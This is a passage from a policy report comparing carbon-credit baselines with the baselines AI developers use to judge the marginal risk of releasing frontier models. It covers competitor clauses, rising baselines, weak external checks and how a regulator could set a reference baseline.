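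For cyberattacks, the first tier covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources", but sets no date for the comparison. In 2021 those resources were mainly manuals and published attack code. By 2026 they also included AI models that can write such code, so a model could become more capable and stay in the first tier. A model reaches the second tier only if it helps attackers by removing "existing bottlenecks". On a literal reading, a model can't remove a bottleneck that a rival's model has already removed.

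Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) starts from a clearer baseline. A model crosses the company's threshold for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks if it would cause additional harm on a severe scale "relative to a baseline without generative AI", so the threshold doesn't move when rivals release new models. Once a model has crossed it, the company has to assess its safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. It may then consider what other companies' public models can do, which can affect how strong the safeguards need to be.

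### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks had no competitor clause. By April 2025, all three companies had a broader clause than Anthropic's original, as Williams and colleagues document.

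The table compares the clause in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, with the one in Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards |
| Proof | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the situation | No standard given |
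| Effect on total risk | The change must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm | The company must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Public announcement | Required | Not required by the clause |
| Comparison with the rival | OpenAI must stay more protective and share information to support this | For the security of weights, matching similar models can be enough |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, and outsiders would learn if OpenAI used its clause. Google DeepMind reasons in a parenthesis that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company could accept weaker safeguards on these grounds without telling anyone.

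However, OpenAI can also take rivals into account in its ordinary safeguard reviews. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each model that crosses a threshold and recommends whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tells the group to weigh, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The conditions in the table apply when OpenAI lowers the required level of safeguards, but not to this ordinary review. A careless rival could therefore make a given set of safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

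Google DeepMind is more cautious in one respect. It lists other companies' models as a factor in release decisions when the danger is misuse, but not when the danger is that a model undermines human control or greatly speeds up AI research. However, it allows comparison with similar models in every risk category when deciding how to protect weights against theft. It argues that high security at one developer does little for society if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another. It recommends its highest security level for models that could fully automate AI research, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

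OpenAI's clause may change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company still applied the existing framework in its 1 September post, *Path to Astra*, when it designated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities.

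### What a developer would need to know

Developers justify these clauses by arguing that stricter safeguards would achieve little. OpenAI says that a careless rival would limit how far its own safeguards can reduce risk. In a 2025 policy that it has since rewritten, Anthropic said that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation, but it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and to press the US government for regulation. Williams and colleagues agree that the reasoning is intuitive but doubt that a developer can know when it applies.

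The developer first has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can't settle this question for its own model is unlikely to settle it for a rival's from press releases and published test scores. If it overestimated the danger of the rival's model, it would have a false reason to relax its own safeguards.

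According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

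The developer must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as filtering the training data, may not be visible in a model's behaviour. Two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. OpenAI's group relies on public evidence of other developers' safeguards, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It is therefore hard to see how OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

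Even if a developer has perfect information about its rival, relaxing its own safeguards may raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which misuse would stay the same. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose 100 people a year look for help with a cyberattack. The rival's model helps everyone who asks, and the developer's equally capable model refuses. If all 100 go to the rival after a refusal, the developer's safeguards prevent nothing. But if 30 of them give up because they have never heard of the rival's model or can't run it on their own computers, dropping the safeguards would raise the number who get help from 70 to 100. Some of the original 70 may also do more damage with two models than with one, since one may be better at finding a weakness and the other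 at writing the attack code.

For other dangers, the argument for relaxing is weaker still. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw exposes its own users to the same danger. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. Google DeepMind treats these dangers separately, which is consistent with this reasoning.

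The hardest case is when a developer is right that its own conduct makes no difference. Williams and colleagues compare it to a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness the mines caused together.

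Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model met the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release models that could each enable the same catastrophe, neither model is critical on a literal reading. The same test would excuse a mine from responsibility for emissions if other mines would have replaced its output.

The centre's researchers also argue that other industries seldom reason this way. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. They mention a partial exception in biology, where a laboratory that starts working with a virus adds little risk if several others already study it, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

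They recommend that companies, industry bodies and policymakers examine competitor baselines more closely, and they don't think anyone should accept the practice as standard without significant analysis and public debate. They leave detailed remedies to later work.

### The argument about a rising baseline

Competitor clauses apply when a rival has weak safeguards, but a post-AI baseline can hide a growing risk even when every developer acts carefully. Suppose a developer releases a model slightly more useful to attackers than the best one available. The developer correctly reports a small added risk relative to the models already on the market, and its model then becomes part of the baseline. The next developer measures from there, also finds a small addition, and releases its model. After several rounds, the newest model may be far more dangerous than anything available at the start, although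 no developer has reported more than a small increase.

Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has warned of "risk creep". The effect resembles baseline inflation at the HFC-23 plants, but it can happen without any developer intending it.

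A developer could also produce this effect alone by splitting one large advance into several small updates. Google DeepMind guards against this by comparing each new version of its models with the last one it fully assessed, so small gains add up until they trigger another full assessment. Its thresholds would also catch a slow rise in risk caused by several companies, because it sets them relative to a world without generative AI. The rising baseline becomes a problem later, when the company decides whether a model above the threshold is safe enough to release.

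A single decision to withhold a model often changes little if an equal one is already available, especially if that model's weights are public. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a developer that restricts a similar one mainly inconveniences its own customers.

The reply is weaker if the rival runs the model on its own servers, because the rival can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Once a second company has relaxed its safeguards, the first has less reason to do either, since it can cite the second company's model as its own baseline. OpenAI's rule limits this because it requires a company to stay more protective than its rival, which two companies can't both do. Under a rule that accepts matching security, two companies could keep justifying the same weak level by pointing to each other.

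The reply also applies only to models that are no better than existing ones. A developer that releases the most capable model can't claim that an equal one is available. It can claim only that the gap is small, and small gaps accumulate. A company that considers its decision in isolation also ignores the possibility of a joint one. If five developers each release a model because the other four would do so anyway, the risk is as high as if none had considered it, although an agreement among all five could have prevented it. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards are effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

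This argument describes how risk could build up unnoticed, but it does not show how much has. The actual trend depends on defenders as well as attackers. If software companies use AI to find and repair weaknesses, a model that could have broken into most systems in 2021 may achieve little against the systems of 2026. A post-AI baseline can account for such improvements, while one fixed in 2021 would overstate the danger unless the developer also updated its assumptions about defence. A fixed baseline is also becoming harder to test against, because researchers would need volunteers who work without AI tools, and ordinary search engines now include such tools.

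A developer that reported risk only against a pre-AI baseline might give readers little help in judging one more release. Reporting it only against a post-AI baseline would hide how far the risk had already risen. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last request is the hardest to meet because no single developer controls the total.

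### What developers gain and who checks

Choosing a post-AI baseline can save a developer money and time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. A company that could justify skipping such a measure would have more computing power for training and customers. Williams and colleagues note that no framework gives competition as a reason for comparing models with rivals', but they think companies may worry about falling behind.

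Developers also have incentives in the other direction. Customers and recruits may prefer a company known for safety, and a company that weakens its safeguards after recognising a risk may find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 and that this weakened its competitive position. The pause shows that a developer may hold back without assurance that rivals will do the same. However, it is limited evidence of restraint because, according to InfoCom, TechCrunch linked it to security incidents at OpenAI.

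The people who judge the comparison mostly work for the company that benefits from it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group may consult independent experts, and OpenAI promises outside tests of some models when these are "available and feasible", but no outsider has to agree before OpenAI lowers a safeguard. At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes several changes in the update but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

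The choice of baseline can also affect what governments learn. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model above one of its critical thresholds poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The company decides whether a model poses such a risk, and it may conclude that it has nothing to report if it considers the added risk low because a similar model is already available.

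Under the Clean Development Mechanism, the project developer paid the validator, but the validator was a separate company and the Executive Board could refuse the credits. OpenAI's promise to share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than a rival's is the closest either competitor clause comes to an external check. To verify that comparison, an outsider would also need reliable information about the rival's safeguards, which OpenAI's framework does not require the rival to provide.

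## What the cases share and where emissions differ from AI risk

The table compares AI developers' practice with the emissions cases. A generous baseline is one that makes the claimant look better. For California's forests, this is a lower figure, because the baseline there measures stored carbon.

| Case | Who set the baseline | Who gained from a generous one | Who checked it | How the error came to light | Size of the error |
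|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical companies' product claims | The company | The company | No outside check required | A research institute assessed the published claims | No estimate in tonnes; none of six companies fully met good practice |
| Indian wind farms | The developer, under the Executive Board's procedure | The developer and the host country | Auditors paid by the developer, then the Board | Researchers compared credited farms with uncredited ones | At least 52% of credits went to farms that clearly did not need them |
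| HFC-23 plants | The Board, using each plant's own records | The plant's owner and, in China, the government | Auditors paid by the developer, then the Board | Plants made less waste gas when they could not earn credits | About a third of credits at one plant; disputed for the whole programme |
| Cookstoves | Crediting programmes, through default values, and developers, through surveys | The developer | Auditors, then the programme | Researchers recalculated the savings from published data | About ten times too many credits |
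| California forests | The state regulator, CARB | The forest owner | Auditors, then CARB | Researchers rebuilt the averages from finer data | 29% of the upfront credits studied |
| Frontier AI models | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer's own staff | Nobody has measured an error | Unknown |

Errors appeared whether a company, a project developer or a regulator set the baseline. When a regulator set it, claimants still had other choices. Some plants changed how much gas they made under the Board's formula for HFC-23, and owners decided which forests to enrol under the regional averages that CARB calculated.

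Most of the errors favoured the claimant. Innocent mistakes would have gone both ways, but adverse selection means that those who gain from a mistake are the most likely to apply. Salzman and Weisbach (2024), in *The Additionality Double Standard*, point out that additionality is a problem whenever a government subsidises any activity, not only carbon reduction. A tax break for home insulation, for example, also goes to people who would have insulated their homes anyway.

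The researchers who found these errors mostly relied on information that the claimant had no reason to distort, such as wind speeds, the Forest Service's sample plots and a factory's waste rate in months when it could not earn credits. Outsiders have much less such information about AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Validators under the Clean Development Mechanism had a similar conflict of interest, but outsiders could at least read the applications.

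Researchers tend to investigate programmes they already suspect, so these cases are not a random sample. A wider review gives a better idea of how common the problem is.

### Evidence across project types

Probst and colleagues' *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* is the broadest review of what credited projects achieved. The team removed duplicates from 64,993 database search results, used software to rank the rest by probable relevance, and screened the top 4,611 by hand. They kept only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside a project or a plant's record before it earned credits. Of the 65 studies left, 14 covered 2,346 credited projects and 51 covered similar activities that earned no credits. Only nine of the 65 were randomised trials, mostly of cookstoves.

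For each project type, the team calculated an offset achievement ratio, the share of credits that represent real reductions:

offset achievement ratio = additionality factor × (baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage) ÷ credits issued

The additionality factor ranges from 0, for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, to 1, for one that depended on the credits. The cement works from the opening section received 35,000 credits for a true reduction of 15,000 tonnes, so its ratio is 43%. If it would have switched fuels without credits, the factor and the ratio are both 0. The team gave projects with more credits more weight in each average.

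| Project type | Credits judged real | Evidence behind the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Two plants in the Clean Development Mechanism and at most three in Russia |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | 48 projects, three studies |
| SF6 (sulphur hexafluoride) destruction | 16% | Two Russian plants |
| Cookstoves | 11% | 52 projects, two studies |
| Wind power | No significant effect, counted as 0% | Chinese projects, one study |
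| Improved forest management | No significant effect, counted as 0% | 106 US projects, two studies |

Overall, the team judged that less than 16% of the credits were real. The calculation covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued, and the team classed 812 million as not real. (Those totals imply 16.5%, slightly more than the published figure.)

Some of the method's limits make this estimate understate the real emission reductions. The team counted statistically insignificant effects as zero, although a lack of significance does not show that an effect is zero. In the forest study by Stapp and colleagues, some types of investment owner logged less after enrolling, while others logged more, and the two effects cancelled out. Other limits make the estimate overstate the reductions. The team left out the risk that fires or felling later release the stored carbon and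 that two projects claim the same tonne. Most of the underlying studies also ignored leakage.

The comparisons used to judge the projects are also baselines, and they can give different results. Two research groups studied the same 26 anti-deforestation projects. One found that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the other found 18.5%. Their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. Both groups found heavy over-crediting, but the precise figure for any one project depends on which group was right.

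The 51 studies of uncredited activities informed the discussion but did not enter the ratios. The ratios also exclude the study of Indian wind farms because it gives only a minimum for over-crediting. Several members of the team, including Schneider, had written studies that the review relies on. Later syntheses, such as 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* and *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), repeat the 16% figure, so they do not independently confirm it.

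### Why the HFC-23 projects score best

HFC-23 projects became the best-known scandal of the Clean Development Mechanism, yet they have the highest ratio in the review. Factories had no reason to burn the gas without payment, so the additionality factor was close to 1. Operators could only exaggerate how much gas there was to burn, and the Board's limits on output and waste rate restricted that exaggeration. A wind farm's claim, by contrast, can fail completely. Even if the developer measures every megawatt-hour correctly and uses a perfect grid emission factor, the credits represent no real reductions if the farm would have been built anyway.

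The SF6 plants show why the limits mattered. Destroying SF6 was just as clearly additional, but the two Russian plants raised their waste gas to as much as 85 times the UN climate science panel's default values, and only 16% of their credits were real.

The 68% is not very reassuring. It rests on five plants at most, and it comes from comparing gas production with and without credits, which would miss any inflation of production before crediting began, as Wara suspected had happened. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out gas that plants destroyed above their limits, which Munnings and colleagues wanted to count. Still, if the ratio held for all 540 million HFC-23 credits issued by July 2015, about 170 million of them would have been false.

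A claim that an AI model adds little risk is more like a wind farm's avoided-emissions claim than an HFC-23 plant's, because it usually depends on whether attackers would have found equivalent help elsewhere. If they would not have, the developer has missed most of the model's effect, however carefully it measured the model's abilities.

### Earlier uses of carbon accounting for AI

Few published works apply carbon accounting to AI risk. The closest is an informal web page, *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*. Ozzie Gooen says in *About This Site* that he wrote most of the website with substantial help from the AI model Claude. The page proposes setting a total for acceptable AI risk and dividing it among organisations, as governments might divide a carbon budget. It also discusses "trust offsets", in which a company pays for safety measures elsewhere to make up for its own risk, and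 raises the question of additionality, which is whether those measures would have happened anyway. It does not discuss baselines for marginal risk.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) use climate reporting as a model for corporate disclosure of AI risks. They estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. They suggest that expectations could vary with a company's role, much as the GHG Protocol's three scopes separate direct from indirect emissions. They also cite evidence that emissions inventories can change behaviour. After Britain required listed companies to include emissions figures in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by roughly 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe.

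*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computing power that AI uses, to encourage efficiency rather than prevent catastrophes. But it explains a weakness that credits share with marginal-risk reports. A scheme that rewards companies for staying below a baseline puts no cap on total emissions, which can rise while every participant earns credits. The Second Thoughts essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* draws more general lessons, such as the need for regulators with large, skilled staffs.

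None of these works compares the record of carbon baselines with the baselines in marginal-risk reports. This report makes that comparison without an established literature to draw on, so the differences between emissions and AI risk need checking one at a time.

### Measuring the total

Gooen's page notes that emissions are physical and measurable, whereas assessing the danger of an AI system requires scenarios and expert judgement. A company whose avoided-emissions claim is disputed can still show investors a fairly firm inventory, but an AI developer's absolute risk estimate is often even less certain than its disputed marginal-risk claim.

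This weakens the case for copying the GHG Protocol's rule directly. Suppose the total probability of a catastrophe is 1.3% a year, but estimators can only place it between 0.3% and 5%. A new model that adds 0.05 percentage points would make no visible difference to that range, so the developer could not use the total to decide whether to release it. A test comparing volunteers with and without the model would be more useful.

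The risk of rare disasters can be quantified, though. Ziosi and colleagues mention an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. Nuclear engineers estimate such risks by tracing how the failure of individual parts could lead to an accident. Comparable models for AI are at an early stage, although researchers have built nine for cyberattacks. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a stand-in for risk.

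The choice between absolute and marginal figures also matters less for some dangers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally prefers marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as a system escaping human control. The new danger would not exist without AI, so its marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline equals its absolute risk, and there is no hypothetical scenario to dispute. If the developer uses a post-AI baseline, there is again a scenario to dispute.

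### Adding up separate reports

A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so the direct emissions of two companies can simply be added together. Probabilities of a catastrophe cannot be added this way, because the same catastrophe may have several sufficient causes.

A commenter on the essay *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme example with invented numbers. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is safe. The probability that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the probability of catastrophe is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% if there were only two developers.

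Each of the three can truthfully report that its presence adds 2.9 percentage points to the risk, but their reports add up to 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the total. Avoided-emissions claims can instead add up to more than the total. In the solar example, the utility, the module supplier and the inverter maker together claimed 300 tonnes for a reduction of 100. An investor who adds up avoided-emissions claims therefore overestimates the benefit, while a regulator who adds up marginal-risk reports underestimates the risk, and both errors make the companies look better than they should.

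The gap depends on the size and cause of the risk. If three developers each posed an independent 1% risk, the total would be 2.97% and each would add about 0.98 percentage points, so their reports would add up to almost the full total. But the essay points out that developers use similar technology, so their risks are probably linked. If one shared flaw had a 1% chance of causing the same disaster at all three, the total would be 1% and each developer could report that it added nothing. Misuse can work the same way, since an attacker refused by one model may turn to another.

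Regulators can check avoided-emissions claims against measured national emissions, but there is no measured total for AI risk that would show how much developers' reports leave out. This makes marginal-risk figures more dangerous in AI than avoided-emissions figures are in climate reporting.

### Checking a claim afterwards

The wind farm at Jangi can be compared with a similar one nearby at Surajbari that went ahead without credits. For an AI model that people can use all over the world, there may be no similar country without it to serve as a comparison. For a catastrophe, there may also be no outcome to compare. Ziosi and colleagues name loss of control over AI as a risk that lacks relevant historical data.

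Fifty years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether a developer's estimate of 0.3 added percentage points was right. The chance of fifty such years would be 52% if the yearly probability of a catastrophe were 1.3%, and 61% if it were 1.0%. Carbon researchers could often correct a baseline after a few years, and regulators could then change the rules, but a correction made after a catastrophe would come too late for the people it had harmed.

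The effects of AI on less extreme harms are in some ways easier to measure than avoided emissions. Fraud and cyberattacks are frequent enough for researchers to look for changes after a release, and developers can run randomised trials with volunteers before release. Such trials are rare for carbon projects, and it would be hard to randomly assign forests to different owners for a century. AI developers may therefore know more than carbon project developers did about the immediate effect of their product, but less about its final consequences. A good trial result makes it easy to overlook how little they know about those consequences.

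The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The harms from a false carbon credit are similar, since nobody can trace a particular flood to it.

### Rewards for a generous baseline

A project developer earns money for every tonne it claims, so even a small exaggeration increases its income. An AI developer has no credits to sell, but a generous baseline helps it justify releasing a model or using cheaper safeguards. This benefit normally comes all at once, when the estimated risk falls below a limit.

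If a developer's policy allows release of models that add no more than 0.1 percentage points of risk, the developer gains nothing by lowering an estimate from 0.03 to 0.01, but has a strong reason to find a baseline that lowers one from 0.12 to 0.09. This incentive is more like the one created by the additionality test than the one created by payments to HFC-23 plants, because the Indian and Chinese wind developers also needed only to pass a benchmark, and small changes in a forecast could be enough. A threshold might therefore produce fewer exaggerated reports, but the exaggerations would be concentrated among the models whose release was most in doubt.

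Carbon credits have buyers who can refuse bad ones and AI risk claims do not, but this difference matters less than one might expect. According to 10 New Insights in Climate Science, most of the 20 largest corporate buyers consistently chose cheap, low-quality credits between 2020 and 2023. They wanted something to count against their emissions, and a false credit served that purpose as well as a real one. The people exposed to an AI developer's mistake would have a stronger interest in the accuracy of its claims, but most of them are not customers and have no say in the release.

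The developer's argument is also reversed. A wind developer had to show that its farm would not exist without the credits, while an AI developer citing a competitor's model argues that the danger would exist even without its own model. The rival model's existence doesn't show that attackers would switch to it, although a real product that anyone may use makes the claim sound more solid than a wind developer's forecast.

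New entrants move the two kinds of baseline in opposite directions. As a country builds cleaner power plants, its grid emission factor falls, and an updated baseline gives the next wind farm fewer credits. A post-AI baseline rises with each more dangerous model. Grid baselines become too generous when nobody updates them, as could have happened in countries that let theirs expire, whereas even a correct update can make a post-AI baseline more generous.

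## How a regulator could set a reference baseline for AI risk reports

A post-AI baseline rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model, and each developer decides what to include in it. A regulator could change both by writing a reference baseline that every reporting developer would have to use. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have rules on how frontier developers assess and report risk, but none of these rules includes one.

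### What the present rules contain

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text).

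A company that signs the code writes its own risk tiers, defines them mainly by what a model can do, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. It has to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it may express the result in a word such as "moderate". Readers can't calculate the change in risk between two reports from such words, and the rating could stay the same even after a large increase.

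The code does allow one kind of comparison with an existing model. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, the developer may skip some of the required work, including tests by independent outside evaluators. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
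- The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. *The EU Code of Practice*, by Siméon Campos of the research organisation SaferAI, explains that in practice a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together can put most of its effort into the large one if it gives the smaller ones similar safeguards.

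These conditions are stricter than the competitor clauses in developers' own frameworks. The code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models and any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Few developers know that much about a rival's closed model. Small increases should also be hard to accumulate, because a model that skipped part of the assessment has not completed it and so apparently can't serve as the next reference. The weak point is that older models can qualify under the code without any assessment.

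The code uses a much looser comparison for protection against theft. A developer need not meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is a post-AI baseline, so each release of a stronger downloadable model exempts more closed models.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. These developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It gives no figure for how likely such incidents would be without AI.

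The closest thing to a baseline in SB 53 is its exclusion of risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore exclude a risk by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it. This makes the exclusion a partial pre-AI baseline. But it isn't tied to a date, so it may grow as people post AI-written material on ordinary websites. It also covers only information, not attacks that a model carries out by itself.

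New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat the exclusion and let developers set the thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as using the same regulatory template. If one state added a baseline, the others could easily copy it.

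### Five releases and three baselines

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The yearly probability of a particular harm was 1.0% before AI. Five developers then each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points. The table gives the figure each developer would report if all five releases went ahead.

| Release | Total risk | Compared with the models already on the market | Compared with a fixed baseline of 1.0% | Compared with a fixed baseline of 1.4% |
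|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.4% | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6% | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.8% | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 2.0% | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Limit | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First release to fail | | None | Third | Fifth |

With the moving baseline, every developer reports an addition of 0.2 points and passes, while the total risk doubles. The 0.25-point limit would never stop such releases, and after twenty the total would be 5%. With a fixed baseline of 1.0%, the third release fails and the total stays at 1.4%.

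The last column shows what happens if the regulator sets the baseline too high. It could set it at 1.4% by estimating the risk after two releases and treating the result as the level before AI. The third and fourth releases then pass, and the total risk reaches 1.8% before the limit stops the fifth. This is a serious error, but a fixed baseline still stops the increase eventually, even when it is wrong.

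A regulator could also set the baseline too low. With a baseline of 0.8%, the developer of the second release would report an addition of 0.6 points, and the release would fail although it should have passed. That developer would have a strong reason to find the mistake and complain. Nobody who gains from a baseline of 1.4% has the same reason, so uncorrected errors will tend to be baselines set too high.

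### Who writes the baseline

A reference baseline describes the world without the developers' models, so setting it doesn't require detailed knowledge of them. This weakens the best argument for letting developers choose the comparison, which is that they know their models better than any regulator does. To estimate how many groups attempt serious cyberattacks and how often they succeed, a government can draw on police and intelligence records that an AI company does not have. At the HFC-23 plants, by contrast, the operators held the records of their own waste rates. An AI regulator would still need developers' test results to estimate the risk with a model.

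The regulator would also need staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, to enforce the RAISE Act and issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The share of the office's costs that each large developer pays does not depend on whether the office approves of the developer's reports.

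Some regulators lack the power to set a baseline. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. A compulsory baseline in California would therefore probably need a new law. In the EU, the chapter's drafters recommended that the AI Office keep issuing guidance on how to comply. That guidance could include a baseline, but the code would remain voluntary.

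Governments can also have a conflict of interest when they set baselines. The national authorities that proposed grid emission factors could gain more credits for their countries by proposing a high figure, and a government that wants to attract AI companies could benefit from a high estimate of the risk without AI. The regulator should therefore publish its data and assumptions, except where they would help attackers. Researchers found the errors in California's forest averages because they could recalculate the averages from public data.

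The baseline also has to be compulsory. If AI developers could choose between the regulator's figure and their own, each would use the one that made its model look safer. Wind farm developers could likewise pick the more favorable figure when they chose between a national grid factor and their own calculation.

### What the baseline describes

"The risk without AI" is too vague to be a baseline, because developers could fill in the details differently. A usable definition would specify the harm, the people who might cause it, their tools, and the period. For example, the baseline could be the probability that, within one year, a group of up to ten trained programmers with a budget of €1 million causes more than $1 billion in damage through a cyberattack, using any software available at the end of 2021 except generative AI.

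A regulator could describe the attackers in a baseline in as much detail as the EU code already describes one kind of attacker. When developers protect a model against theft, they have to consider outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These groups have their own infrastructure but no prior access to the company.

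A baseline averaged over different attackers can hide a large effect. Suppose that novices complete a dangerous task 5% of the time without AI and experts 45% of the time, and that the regulator sets a single baseline at the average, 25%. A new model raises the novices' success rate to 20%. Their chances have quadrupled, but 20% is below the baseline, so a developer that tested only novices could report no added risk. Separate baselines for novices and experts would show an increase of 15 percentage points. With a single baseline, developers could choose to test the group that made their model look safer, much as owners of dense forests gained from California's regional averages through adverse selection.

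A regulator would also need to specify carefully which tools the baseline includes. OpenAI's biological baseline refers to "tools available in 2021", while Google DeepMind's excludes generative AI. A regulator could combine the two by fixing a date and explicitly excluding generative AI. It would then have to decide whether to count ordinary search results, since many web pages now contain AI-written text.

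### How to estimate the risk without AI

A regulator can start with the historical record, but for rare harms the record gives only an upper limit on the baseline probability. If a type of attack has not happened in 50 years, its yearly probability is unlikely to be above 6%, because the chance of 50 years without an attack would then be below 5%. The same record provides almost no evidence about whether the probability is 1.0% or 1.4%.

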